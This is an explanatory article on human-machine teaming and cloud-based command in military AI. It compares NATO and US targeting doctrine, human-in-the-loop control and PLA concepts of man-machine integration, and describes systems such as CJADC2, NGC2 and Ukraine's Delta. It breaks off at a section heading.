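# Human-machine teaming and cloud-based command in military AI: what "man-machine integration" means and how far humans can oversee it

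## Command, targeting and the human decision: the basic terms

Human-machine teaming is an arrangement in which people and software or robots divide a task and adapt to each other while doing it. Armed forces are now bringing it into their headquarters. Shared computers collect data from drones, satellites and radars, software sorts the data and proposes targets or plans, and officers approve or reject the proposals. Chinese military writers refer instead to man-machine integration, an idea with several variants. For years, public debate about military AI focused on weapons that might fire by themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for Danish defence officials, argues that the wars in Ukraine and Gaza show AI moving beyond individual weapons into the planning and command of whole operations. Judging how much control people keep over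 such systems requires some older military terms.

### What commanders and staffs do

To command is to direct armed forces with legal authority. The Australian Defence Force's doctrine manual *Command* (2024) describes it as thinking, judging and deciding what subordinates will and will not do. A brigade commander might decide to hold a river crossing until the weekend, give most of the artillery to the northern battalion, and accept that the southern road will stay thinly guarded. These are choices about aims, forces and risk. Commanders can delegate decisions, but under the Australian doctrine they still answer for what happens under their command, whatever they personally knew or did, so they cannot pass the blame for a bad decision to the software that recommended it.

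The staff are the officers and specialists who support the commander. They gather and analyse information, make recommendations, draft plans and orders, and monitor the operation. A competent commander could do much of this alone, but "very slowly", according to the manual. Staff officers also take routine decisions within limits that the commander sets. Soldiers call the whole activity "command and control". Control means steering forces towards the commander's aim through direction and feedback.

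Most of the software in this field does staff work, which has more influence than its supporting role suggests. The Australian manual gives the Battle of Britain as its example. In 1940 German radars were more capable than British ones, but the Royal Air Force had an advantage in how it handled reports. Radar stations sent their reports to a filter room, where staff resolved the contradictions. Operations staff then combined the filtered reports with those of observers and with data on friendly forces to decide which fighters to send where. The filter room staff did not order pilots into the air, but if they had wrongly dismissed a formation of bombers, the people who did give the orders might never have heard of it.

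### How targeting differs from command

Targeting is narrower than command. It means choosing particular things to act against and the means to use against each. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) lists five kinds of target: facilities, individuals, virtual entities, equipment and organisations. The means need not be lethal, and can include cyber operations as well as bombs. If a commander aims to hold the river crossing, choosing to destroy one bridge-laying vehicle tonight with two rockets is a targeting decision that serves that aim.

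In NATO's joint targeting cycle, the commander first states objectives and limits. Staff then study the enemy, propose targets, and check whether each one fits the objectives, the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). They work out which means would suit each target, and the commander approves a ranked list. Units plan and carry out the attacks, and analysts assess the results. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff use a six-phase cycle whose phases have nearly the same names.

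That cycle suits targets that staff have studied in advance. When something turns up during the day's fighting, NATO forces use a faster sequence within it, dynamic targeting, which has seven steps:

1. **Find:** sensors or analysts detect something that may deserve attention.
2. **Fix:** more closely focused sensors establish what it is and exactly where it is, and staff estimate how long the chance to strike will last.
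3. **Track:** sensors keep watching, so that the identification holds and staff can see how civilians nearby are moving.
4. **Target:** staff clear the remaining restrictions and choose a weapon, and someone with the authority to do so gives final approval.
5. **Engage:** the chosen unit attacks while others monitor the target and its surroundings.
6. **Exploit:** forces use whatever opportunities the attack has opened.
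7. **Assess:** analysts judge whether the attack had the intended effect and whether to strike again.

Final approval comes in the fourth step and depends on several findings that other people or machines have supplied. Positive identification is reasonable certainty that the thing at a given location is a valid military objective. The no-strike list names objects that law or policy protects, such as hospitals. A collateral damage estimate approximates the unintended casualties and destruction that an attack might cause. Calling something a target does not establish any of these findings. Under NATO doctrine, it also does not mean that forces may lawfully attack the thing, and any engagement first requires a legal assessment. A target nomination is therefore only a proposal to attack a person, object or place.

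Who may approve a strike also varies. NATO calls this power "target engagement authority", and a senior commander may delegate it after weighing the kind of target, the risk, the weapon and the expected collateral damage. A general might have to approve a strike on a building in a city, while a major might approve one on a vehicle in open country.

### Software that advises and weapons that attack

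A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends things for a person to decide on, but does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) distinguishes descriptive, predictive and prescriptive uses of decision support. Descriptive software might put reports from many sensors on one map, predictive software might estimate where a convoy will be at dusk, and prescriptive software might advise the commander to attack the convoy at a ford. The US military's Maven Smart System, which helps turn sensor data into proposed targets, is a decision-support system.

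Some machines can attack with or without human approval, depending on how their crews use them. A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles an area and then dives into its target. Bode notes that operators usually approve the attack, but she also cites reports from Ukraine of munitions that use force without human approval in the last stage of flight.

When a decision-support system is in use, a person still gives the order, but the software can largely determine what that order is. If cameras record four hundred vehicles in a morning and the software forwards six, the officer decides only about those six and cannot tell from the screen whether the software wrongly discarded a seventh. The same software may also have labelled each vehicle, estimated the collateral damage and put one request at the top of the queue. Bode points out that such outputs also lack the context people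 need to make sense of changing human behaviour. For example, a pickup truck that visits three trenches in an hour may be carrying ammunition or bread. Officers under pressure are also prone to automation bias, which here means the habit of following a machine's advice when it is wrong.

Human staffs discard, rank and mislabel things too, and no staff could look through everything that modern sensors collect. That volume makes a strong case for the software. But an officer can't question software as easily as a human analyst. The analyst can usually explain why she left out the seventh vehicle, while Trabucco and Larsen warn that the reasoning behind a machine's recommendation is often hard to understand.

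### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about military AI commonly describe the human role by its place in a decision "loop". An air-defence battery guarding an airfield illustrates how that place can vary. Its radar detects a fast object approaching the runway, and its software classifies the object as a missile.

With a person *in the loop*, the battery launches an interceptor only if an operator authorises it. With a person *on the loop*, the battery fires unless the operator cancels the launch before a countdown ends. Bode describes this role as a time-restricted veto. With people *out of the loop*, the crew switches the battery on, and it detects targets, selects them and fires without supervision. Bode reserves the term "autonomous weapon system" for this last arrangement, though a supervised battery whose operator does not intervene has also selected and attacked a target by itself.

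Which of the three labels applies may matter little when a system misclassifies a target. During the Iraq War in 2003, a US Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado jet. According to Trabucco and Larsen, its algorithms had misclassified the jet's manoeuvre as a missile launch against the sites that the battery was protecting. Classification comes before the stage at which the three arrangements differ. An operator who sees little more than the word "missile" is misled in the same way whether the system needs permission to fire or merely allows a veto.

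The labels omit how much the person knows. An operator who can see the raw radar track, the flight plans of friendly aircraft and the software's record of past mistakes knows more than one who sees only a red symbol, although both are in the loop. Bode argues that a human placed at the end of the process risks being "ornamental rather than meaningful", because the rule that put the person there seldom takes account of what people need to judge well.

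The term "in the loop" also doesn't specify how long a person spends on a decision. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), Peter Layton discusses Lavender, software that the Israel Defense Forces used in Gaza to pick out people it linked to Hamas. He writes that humans approved each target, but often after only 20 seconds. Layton is reporting this secondhand, and the duration alone doesn't show what an officer checked beforehand. If the figure is right, though, the humans were "in the loop" even though their review was very thin. A crew facing a real missile may also have only seconds, but it can still decide soundly if it has trained for the case and its commanders have set clear rules in advance.

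The labels also don't show whether the person can refuse in practice. A console may have a reject button that operators rarely dare to press, because each rejection needs a written explanation or because a superior expects a certain number of strikes a day. An operator on the loop must also notice the problem before the countdown ends, so the strike goes ahead by default if the operator is distracted.

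Meaningful human control is the disputed standard that people must have enough understanding of the use of force, and enough time and power to influence it, to be responsible for it. Its supporters disagree about how much is enough. Some accounts apply the standard to the moment of attack, and others to the whole life of a system, from design to retirement.

### Cloud, edge and the division of work

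The cloud is a set of remote servers that hold data and run software for many users over a network. Cloud-based command relies on these servers. The military idea grew out of the network-centred concepts of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Trabucco and Larsen describe the "combat cloud" as a shared network through which units could continuously exchange information, so that one unit could aim using another unit's sensor data. Civilian firms now supply much of the equipment. For example, the US military's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract includes Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google.

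Edge computing happens on or near the unit, vehicle or sensor, for instance on a processor inside a drone. It can continue when the network is down. A small machine in the field usually has less computing power than a data centre, and while it is cut off it can use only the data it has stored and what its own sensors detect.

Teaming concerns how people and these machines share work. Bode reads British and American military documents as mostly treating the machine as a tool under human direction and giving each side the tasks it does best. Researchers in system engineering have long objected that handing a task to a machine also changes the task left to the person. Someone who used to search for aircraft now watches a screen while software does the searching, and people are poor at staying vigilant. Bode concludes that the ability to choose and act becomes spread across people and software,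 so examining either alone will miss part of how a decision was made.

### An invented strike request

The following fictional case shows these terms in order. At 14:06 a drone films a truck under trees on the outskirts of a village. A processor on the drone (“at the edge”) compares the truck's outline with stored examples and labels it "rocket launcher", with a confidence score of 0.87. The score expresses how strongly the software favours that label. It does not mean there is an 87 per cent chance that the label is right, or that an attack would be lawful. The truck could be a well-drilling rig, which has a similar outline when its mast is folded down.

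The drone sends the label, a short clip and the coordinates to a cloud server. Software there finds that forty minutes earlier a radar traced rocket fire to a field two kilometres away, and links the two reports. It checks the no-strike list, which the drone does not carry, and finds a clinic 180 metres from the truck. It then estimates collateral damage, proposes two guided rockets from a nearby battery, and places the request third in a queue.

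The request reaches a major who holds target engagement authority for vehicles in that area. Her screen shows the clip, the label, the score, the link to the earlier rocket fire, the distance to the clinic and the estimate. It does not show that the clinic's entry on the list is five months old, or that the software has mislabelled two drilling rigs as launchers this week. The drone has fuel for eleven more minutes over the village. She can approve the strike, reject it, or ask for a second pass from a lower angle, which would take four of those minutes.

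## What "man-machine integration" means in Chinese and Western doctrine

The major who must decide about the truck shares that decision with software. Chinese military writers have several terms for this kind of sharing, and English translators often render them all as "man-machine integration". Some of the terms mean only that a person and a computer each do part of a job, while another refers to a physical link between a computer and a brain. A reader who treats them as synonyms could conclude that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants to connect its generals' brains to computers, when the writer may only want better planning software.

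### The theory of intelligentized warfare

The terms belong to a theory of how war is changing. Chinese military writers expect mechanized and informatized war to be followed by intelligentized warfare, which is built around AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, explains the three steps. Mechanization gives an army enough modern tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization connects them and turns what they do and detect into digital data. Intelligentization uses AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. In 2020, China's leader, Xi Jinping, named the three steps together as the way to a world-class military by mid-century.

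Chinese writers disagree about how new this would be. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida's study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, surveys the debate, largely through the PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University compare the arrival of AI to that of gunpowder and the steam engine. Wang Li, who works for a state electronics company, sees a continuation of the networked warfare the PLA already prepares for. Iida attributes the disagreement to different forecasts. Writers who expect AI to match or surpass human intelligence fairly soon expect a revolution, while those who expect it to remain an aid expect gradual change.

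Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, civilian scholars who teach international relations in Beijing, take a more restrained view in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (贾 and 王, 2020). They describe current AI as a tool that processes data according to explicit rules. They argue that it makes each unit more capable and speeds up decisions, but that the result is still informatized war with smarter units. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) found a bolder view in the Chinese articles they read for CNA, another American research organisation. They write that the PLA is imagining a battlefield on which AI and autonomy dominate.

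The practical argument for bringing machines into command is speed. On 18 May 2021, contributors to PLA Daily (2021) called decisions that rest on a commander's experience alone dull and slow. They measured the pace of war with the OODA loop, an American model in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts, and tries to finish before the other does. By their count, a cycle took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones found and struck targets almost simultaneously. The series is weaker evidence than it seems, because its last entry describes a single aircraft that carries both the camera and the weapon, and a general deciding where to commit a division isn't under the same time pressure as a drone crew looking at a tank.

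### Collaboration, fusion and the brain

Human-machine collaborative decision-making (人机协同决策) means that a person and a computer each do the part of a decision that suits them. *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (飯田 2020), the original version of Iida's study, uses the term, in Japanese characters, for the arrangement that PLA writers expect to become normal. Dong Jianmin, writing in *China National Defense Daily* in 2019, argued that human brains and senses can't keep up with the volume of changing information about a battle, so commanders who rely on themselves alone will decide too late. Li Minghai of the National Defense University would leave high-level decisions that need some artistry to people, who are more creative and flexible, and give the calculations to machines, which are fast and precise and don't tire.

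The terminology is still unsettled. Iida found "joint", "mixed" and "collaborative" versions of the phrase in use side by side, and took this to mean that the writers had not agreed on how to divide the roles. A working group at Tsinghua University was still compiling definitions of military AI terms when it published CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), whose title describes the results as interim. The shorter term 人机协同, "human-machine coordination", also covers combat, where the machine may be another aircraft. Wang and colleagues point to footage of a GJ-11 drone operating with a crewed J-20 fighter.

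Human-machine fusion (人机融合) suggests a closer union, but writers disagree about what would fuse. In 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Science and Technology Commission under China's top military body, called "human-machine hybrid intelligence" the highest form of future intelligence. Kania (2020), in *Minds at War*, interprets his remark as referring to a blend that draws on brain science and brain-computer interfaces. Engineers can use "fusion" in a more ordinary sense. In *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use it for a partnership that requires no device attached to the head, in which people contribute intuition and an understanding of context, and machines contribute fast computation and analysis of large amounts of data.

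Brain-machine integration (脑机融合), which Kania also translates as brain-machine fusion, does involve such a device. A team at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology has worked on brain-machine interfaces for more than twenty years. The team records the brain's electrical activity, and a computer converts the signals into commands. People have used the technology to operate a robot, drive a vehicle and control a computer. Scholars at the university also imagine linking commanders' brains in a network so that they could share their understanding of a battle. Wu Haitao, a military medical researcher who expects much from this idea, concedes that the technology is "far from mature". An order to a brigade, which contains an aim, limits and reasons, is more complex than the few simple commands needed to steer a robot.

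The terms can be compared using an imagined case in which a colonel has to choose a new site for an air-defence battery. In collaborative decision-making, software compares thirty sites and ranks the best three, and she rejects the first because she knows that the bridge leading to it won't carry the launchers. A fused system in the engineers' sense would add her objection to its calculation, check the other sites for weak bridges and produce a new ranking. Brain-machine integration would let her send the objection through electrodes instead of a keyboard, but it would not in itself change who chose the site.

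### Where "command through the cloud" comes from

Kania writes that Chinese thinkers expect future intelligentized operations to involve autonomous weapons across several domains, with "command exercised through brain-machine integration, enabled by cloud infrastructure". The sentence is her English summary of an article published in *PLA Daily* on 1 March 2018, headlined as an explanation of intelligentized operations in six key words. Elsewhere in her notes she cites a piece by Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, from the same paper on the same day, on how to understand such operations. The two headlines may belong to a single article, in which case the formulation would come from these two theorists.

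The sentence is easy to misread because Chinese writers use "brain" both for the organ and as a metaphor. In 2019 Li Minghai described a "cloud brain" that would connect scattered units, gather their information and play a central role in command and control. He claimed it could rebuild its network quickly after a cyberattack. This cloud brain is a computer system and requires no electrodes. In 2020 Xu Chunlei and two co-authors described a "command brain". They wrote that present command systems are external tools that help a commander, while future systems will be an extension of the commander's own brain. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) describes a broader shift of attention from individual weapons towards a "battle brain".

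A *PLA Daily* page of 11 February 2020 describes the cloud more concretely. Its contributors propose a system of "cloud storage, cloud computing and cloud intelligence" to combine information from different sources and recognise targets. PLA Daily (2020) also contains the line that informatized war keeps the human in the loop, whereas intelligentized war puts "data in the loop". The contributors apply this line to cleaning data, searching for information and recognising patterns, where they want machines to do most of the work and people to assist. Out of context, it could be misread as a plan to remove people from decisions to kill. The change is still large, since it gives software the work of the Battle of Britain's filter rooms.

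### What is official

Chinese leaders have endorsed part of this theory. In 2016, the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, urged the PLA to use AI in operational command, planning and decision support. The 2019 defence white paper states that war is evolving towards informatized warfare and that intelligentized warfare is on the horizon. Xi used the word "intelligentization" three times in his report to the party congress of October 2022. These statements commit the PLA to using AI in headquarters but do not specify which decisions must remain with people.

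The official status of the more detailed ideas is harder to judge. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) argues that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a National Defense University textbook, marks a "decisive doctrinal turn" because it makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict and relies on human-machine collaboration to gain an advantage in decision-making. Yet *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) says that the PLA had adopted neither a definition of intelligentization nor a formal plan for it. The two judgements conflict less than they appear to, because officers can learn a way of thinking from a textbook before any regulations set out what they must do.

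Brain-machine command is further from official doctrine. Kania considers the general line of thought relatively authoritative, because senior military scientists have repeated it for nearly a decade, but she thinks these concepts are unlikely to be part of doctrine. In her account of how such ideas move through the PLA, a prominent researcher proposes one, others debate it and change its meaning, and it may eventually enter official planning. By that measure, when she wrote in 2020, brain-machine command was a research programme that theorists writing in newspapers had taken up.

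### Which decisions machines would take

In 2019, Yuan Yi and two colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science proposed dividing authority between humans and AI by level of command. According to Iida, AI would play the central part in tactical decisions, including choosing targets and authorising attacks. They were thinking especially of air, missile and network defence, where people may react too slowly. Humans would still command directly when a case was politically sensitive, had a special purpose or arose in a complex environment. At the campaign level, the next one up, AI could take over part of planning operations, assigning tasks and allocating resources. People would keep strategic decisions, including when to begin and end the fighting and how to control weapons that can cause mass casualties.

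This scheme leaves humans the decisions that matter most to a government, but it allows machines to order individual attacks. A person who controls whether a war starts may therefore know little about any particular building that the army destroys. The exception for complex environments could cover most fighting near civilians, depending on who decides what counts as complex.

Li and colleagues divide decisions by uncertainty instead of rank. Their paper, funded by Chinese science foundations and a defence technology fund, reviews research on military, medical and driving systems. They propose a two-layer system. The first layer collects and combines different kinds of data and analyses the situation. In the second, people and software make decisions in one of three modes.

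The human-led mode suits open-ended, highly uncertain tasks. Software extends the person's reasoning, and the person remains in the loop. Judging whether an enemy withdrawal is a trap would be one example. The machine-led mode suits less uncertain tasks, for which engineers build models of human thinking into an automated process. An example might be assigning interceptors to a dozen rockets whose paths the radar has already measured. In the collaborative mode, person and machine have complementary strengths and work as equals. To plan a supply route, for example, software could calculate fuel and travel times while an officer added what she had heard that morning about hostile villages.

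Uncertainty is a better basis for dividing labour than rank, since tactical decisions can be as uncertain as strategic ones. The rocket and the pickup truck outside a trench are both tactical targets, but only the truck leaves much doubt about what it is. Uncertainty is hard to measure, however. Software that has misclassified an aircraft, as the Patriot battery's did in 2003, may report no uncertainty, and the system would then choose the machine-led mode when a person was needed. Li and colleagues say researchers still have to develop ways to allocate tasks between people and machines. They also write that such systems cannot work independently where safety is critical, because of ethical constraints and imperfect ways of establishing trust.

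More recent military writing gives the machine wider scope. In 2025 Gao and Chen, from an air-defence brigade in the command that faces Taiwan, described a model that resembles a ride-hailing service. The system would publish a live list of targets, compare the available weapons and assign the strikes before "autonomously closing the kill chain" (the targeting cycle), in the translation by Wang and colleagues. Commanders would not decide beforehand which launcher or aircraft should attack. Gao and Chen call the software a decision-support system, but if nobody approves the assignment, the software is making the decision.

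Other officers leave more to human judgement. In an article of 18 March 2021 on precision strikes, contributors to PLA Daily (2021) expected AI to search sensor reports and public internet sources for possible targets. People would then combine the results with their own thinking and experience to decide which parts of an enemy's command system were worth striking.

### Chinese arguments against handing over command

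*PLA Daily* has also published the view that AI cannot replace commanders. Wang Ronghui of the Army Academy of Armored Forces argued there in 2019 that big data, deep learning and advanced chips are products of human wisdom, and that machines cannot surpass human creativity or flexibility. Humans would remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare", in Iida's translation. His first point is weak, since people have built plenty of machines that outperform them at particular tasks. The second depends on how far AI advances, which Chinese writers disagree about.

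Liu Kui, from the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that an AI model cannot take responsibility for an action, so its users must ask it suitable questions, know its limits and establish who will answer for the result. His argument doesn't depend on any forecast, and would hold even for software that made fewer mistakes than any general. The Australian doctrine of command sets out much the same position.

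The doubts about data are the most specific. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 and found 132 that dealt with military AI. Several contributors explained why methods that work on the civilian internet may fail in war. Many of these methods learn from examples that people have labelled correctly, such as photographs marked "cat" or "not cat". Reconnaissance produces unlabelled material, and the enemy deliberately adds false material to it. If a program learns what a missile launcher looks like from pictures that include wooden decoys, it learns to identify decoys as launchers, and its makers may not discover the error until it is used in combat.

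Wang and colleagues found the same complaint when they reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025. Chinese researchers lack real data on underwater conditions and complex air combat, and try to compensate with simulations and with algorithms that need fewer examples. They also worry about "information cocoons", in which a system keeps showing its users one pattern until they stop looking for others. If software predicts an attack along a coast road, for instance, the staff may send most of their drones there, collect more data about it and miss an enemy column in the hills.

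These concerns have a longer history. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which defence experts described the obstacles they saw to developing and fielding AI. The Chinese navy's newspaper also covered AI's limits in a series meant to help ordinary personnel understand intelligent warfare, which included *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024).

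### Does the PLA overestimate AI?

Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, takes up this suspicion, which some American experts share. The best evidence for it is a three-phase forecast he found in *PLA Daily*. At first, a commander would question a language model that had learned from past wars. Later, the model would write plans for reconnaissance, fire and whole operations under the commander's guidance. In the last phase, AI would dominate decisions from planning to combat. Some contributors thought this phase likely because language models had scored so well in exams, including the American bar exam, that they might one day surpass most commanders.

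That inference skips several steps. In an examination, every candidate gets the same question with accurate information, and the marker knows the answer. A commander works from reports that may be wrong and faces an opponent who benefits from the errors. Contributors also cited AlphaZero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Because both sides in Go see the whole board and the rules never change, a computer can get reliable results from millions of practice games.

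Takagi compares such hopes with those of Giulio Douhet, the Italian theorist who argued in the 1920s that bombers alone could break an enemy's will. In the Second World War, no country surrendered because of strategic bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. Takagi finds the PLA "deeply aware" of AI's dangers and limits, and aware that its reforms might rest on an overestimate, so he does not conclude that the PLA as a whole has made Douhet's mistake. He thinks it is betting on AI anyway because it hopes to design a new form of war before its rivals do. He notes that Germany worked out the theory of blitzkrieg while tanks were still primitive.

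Takagi found contributors discussing unintended escalation and weapons that escape control, but Wang and colleagues found little on either in their later sample. That sample leaned heavily on technical journals, where engineers write about tracking and guidance, while Takagi read essays on military theory. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the PLA may also confine sensitive discussion to publications that outsiders can't see.

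Published ambitions are weak evidence of what equipment is in use. Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications from the period they studied discussed faster decision loops and cooperation among many AI agents only as concepts, although units did report using AI in warehouses. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers had tested swarm software on real drones and that one operator could control more than 200 of them. Such a demonstration shows progress in flying drones together, but not in commanding a campaign. Nouwens concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far China's current forces have adopted AI.

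### Western versions of the same idea

The American counterpart dates from the Third Offset, a Pentagon effort in the mid-2010s to counter the growing strength of China and Russia with new technology. In a December 2015 speech, its main advocate, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work, distinguished two ideas that are now often both called "teaming." In human-machine collaboration, a computer helps a person make better decisions faster, as when an F-35 fighter combines data from many sensors and displays the result in the pilot's helmet. In human-machine combat teaming, crews fight alongside uncrewed systems, as when an Apache helicopter works with a Gray Eagle drone. The Chinese distinction between collaborative decision-making and collaborative operations is nearly the same.

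Work illustrated his argument with a 2005 chess tournament that two amateurs using ordinary computers won against grandmasters and strong programs. The result suggested that a good team could beat a better player or a better machine. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. War is much less orderly than chess, so people may stay useful in it for longer, but the example is no reason to think that a team will always beat a machine working alone.

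British usage is broader. The Ministry of Defence's 2018 concept note *Human-Machine Teaming* explored how to combine people, AI and robots throughout the forces. A concept note examines ideas for the future and doesn't bind commanders as doctrine does. In 2022 the ministry made human-machine teaming its default approach to adopting AI, for legal and ethical reasons and because it expected human judgement and fast analysis to achieve more together. NATO's 2021 AI strategy concentrates on limits. Its principle of governability calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

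None of these statements specifies how much a person must know or how much time they must have before approving a strike. The table shows what each concept leaves to people.

| Concept | What the machine does | What it leaves to the human | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative decision-making (人机协同决策) | Processes data, calculates and compares options | High-level choices that need creativity and judgement | Common in PLA writing; the wording varies |
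| Human-machine fusion, in the version of Li and colleagues | Assists, leads or shares equally, depending on uncertainty | Open-ended decisions, and a share of the others | A research framework |
| Brain-machine integration (脑机融合) | Turns brain signals into commands | The intention, and in principle the choice | Experimental; unlikely to be doctrine, according to Kania |
| Authority by level of command (Yuan Yi and colleagues) | Chooses and attacks many tactical targets, and does part of campaign planning | Sensitive tactical cases and final strategic decisions | A proposal by military researchers |
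| US human-machine collaboration | Combines and displays information | The decision | A Pentagon idea of the Third Offset |
| US combat teaming | Scouts or fights alongside crews | Direction of the mission; authority over weapons varies | A Pentagon idea of the Third Offset |
| British human-machine teaming | Analyses data at high speed | Context and judgement | Default approach to AI since 2022 |
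| NATO's governability principle | Carries out its intended functions | The ability to intervene and switch it off | An agreed principle |

### How different China and the West are

Work himself helped to popularise a contrast between the two sides when he suggested in the same speech that authoritarian governments would drift towards complete automation because they distrust their own people, while the United States would rely on the skill of its troops. Some Chinese evidence fits this view. The PLA complains of "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make a decision, deploy forces or handle surprises. Wang and colleagues think it worth watching whether the PLA uses AI to compensate for such officers. Li Minghai expected that AI might one day make strategic decisions with no human involved.

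But Li's prediction is unusual. Iida found no consensus, but did find a firmly rooted view that people should have the final say at high levels of command. At the tactical level, Yuan Yi and his colleagues recommended automation for air defence, which has Western precedents. Patriot batteries and the close-in guns on American warships have had automatic modes for decades. Wang and colleagues conclude that the uses of AI the PLA concentrates on "do not differ markedly" from those that other countries emphasise, and Takagi found the dangers that *PLA Daily* discusses similar to those in American articles. The engineering literature also overlaps. Li and colleagues cite *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the 1960 paper in which the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people should set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work.

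Much of the apparent contrast between Chinese and Western doctrine comes from comparing different kinds of document. A Chinese theorist's essay about linked brains looks alarming beside a British policy on responsible AI, but American research is a fairer comparison. In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme to develop brain interfaces that healthy soldiers could use without surgery. Possible uses included controlling drone swarms.

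The two sides may still organise command differently. Kania (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, expects the PLA's approach to diverge from the American one because of its strategic culture and how it operates as an organisation. Two armies using the same software could give a captain very different freedom to reject its advice, depending on how far each centralises command.

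## How cloud-based command works and what happens when the link fails

An officer's freedom to reject a machine's advice also depends on where the machine is. If the software runs on a server a thousand kilometres away, she can consult it only while the radios, cables and satellites connecting her to it work, and her screen always lags slightly behind events.

The United States and Ukraine both have large efforts to build such chains. The US effort, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), is a strategy for connecting the sensors and weapons of all US services and allies through many separate programmes. Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat* (2025) illustrates the aim with a missile attack. An Army radar detects the missiles, a Navy ship tracks them and an Air Force interceptor calculates how to hit them. Today, operators can lose minutes relaying such a warning by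 radio, whereas connected systems would share it within seconds. Ukraine's Delta is a single system that Ukrainian forces already use in combat.

### Six layers from sensor to order

CJADC2 and Delta have roughly the same layers, with sensors at the bottom. Delta combines video from reconnaissance and strike drones with radio intercepts and satellite images, according to UA.News' *Ukraine will grant Germany access to the DELTA digital combat system*. Soldiers also manually enter what they see.

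A network carries these reports to other units. It may use radios or a private 5G mobile network near the front, and cables and satellites further back. The Pentagon is still merging some of its networks. According to *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands* (Harper, 2026), the headquarters that direct American operations around the world are due to move their everyday computing onto one shared network by the end of September 2028.

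The shared data store makes reports from different systems usable together. An artillery unit's software and a supply unit's software may give the same bridge different names and record its position in different formats. The US Army's main project for new command software, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), has a "common data layer" that converts such records into a common form and keeps a register of what data exist. In June 2026 the Army chose the technology company Anduril to lead work on this layer, according to its announcement *Army and industry align on common data baseline*. Another company, Palantir, is helping to connect data in the cloud with data on machines in the field.

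Models then search the data for patterns. Delta's Avengers program detects enemy equipment in thousands of video streams at once, according to *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025). The American Maven system does similar work.

The results appear on a screen as the common operational picture. US Army doctrine defines this as "a single display of relevant information within a commander's area of interest", built on data that several commands share. A platoon leader's display may show the vehicles in the next valley while a general's shows the whole front, but both draw on the same records, so one wrong entry can mislead both officers.

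Orders and requests travel back through the same system. Delta's developers are testing a module called Order Desk, which replaces scattered messages and phone calls about supplies. A soldier enters the cargo and the destination, and everyone involved can follow the order from approval to delivery. UA.News' *W systemie bojowym DELTA uruchomiono funkcję śledzenia dostaw sprzętu na pozycje* reports that the module handled more than 10,000 orders, totalling almost 500 tonnes of cargo, in a month and a half. The module covers only logistics so far, but the developers may extend it to other operational tasks.

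### The American cloud in 2026

The 2022 Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract lets four commercial providers compete for up to $9 billion of work over ten years. Orders so far total more than $3.9 billion, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Rebrands JWCC Next as Unified Cloud Marketplace*. On 8 September 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which buys and runs much of the Pentagon's computing, invited bids for a successor worth up to $21.6 billion over ten years, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract*. MeriTalk's *DISA's Marshall Says Unified Cloud Marketplace Will Expand DOD Cloud Access* reports that a DISA official projected an award between July and September 2027.

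DISA plans for times when users have a poor connection. Its draft terms asked for computers that a soldier can carry or mount in a vehicle, data centres that troops can move, and AI tools that keep working when the link is weak or absent.

The Army is also moving NGC2 beyond trials. In October 2026 it awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend the system to more units, beginning with I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Five months earlier, the 4th Infantry Division had used NGC2 in a large exercise in Colorado that included cyber and electromagnetic attacks modelled on real threats. The Army counts this exercise among the trials that validated the system. An army's praise for its own exercise is limited evidence, though, because the people playing the enemy follow safety rules and a timetable that would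 not constrain a real enemy.

### Delta after four years of full-scale war

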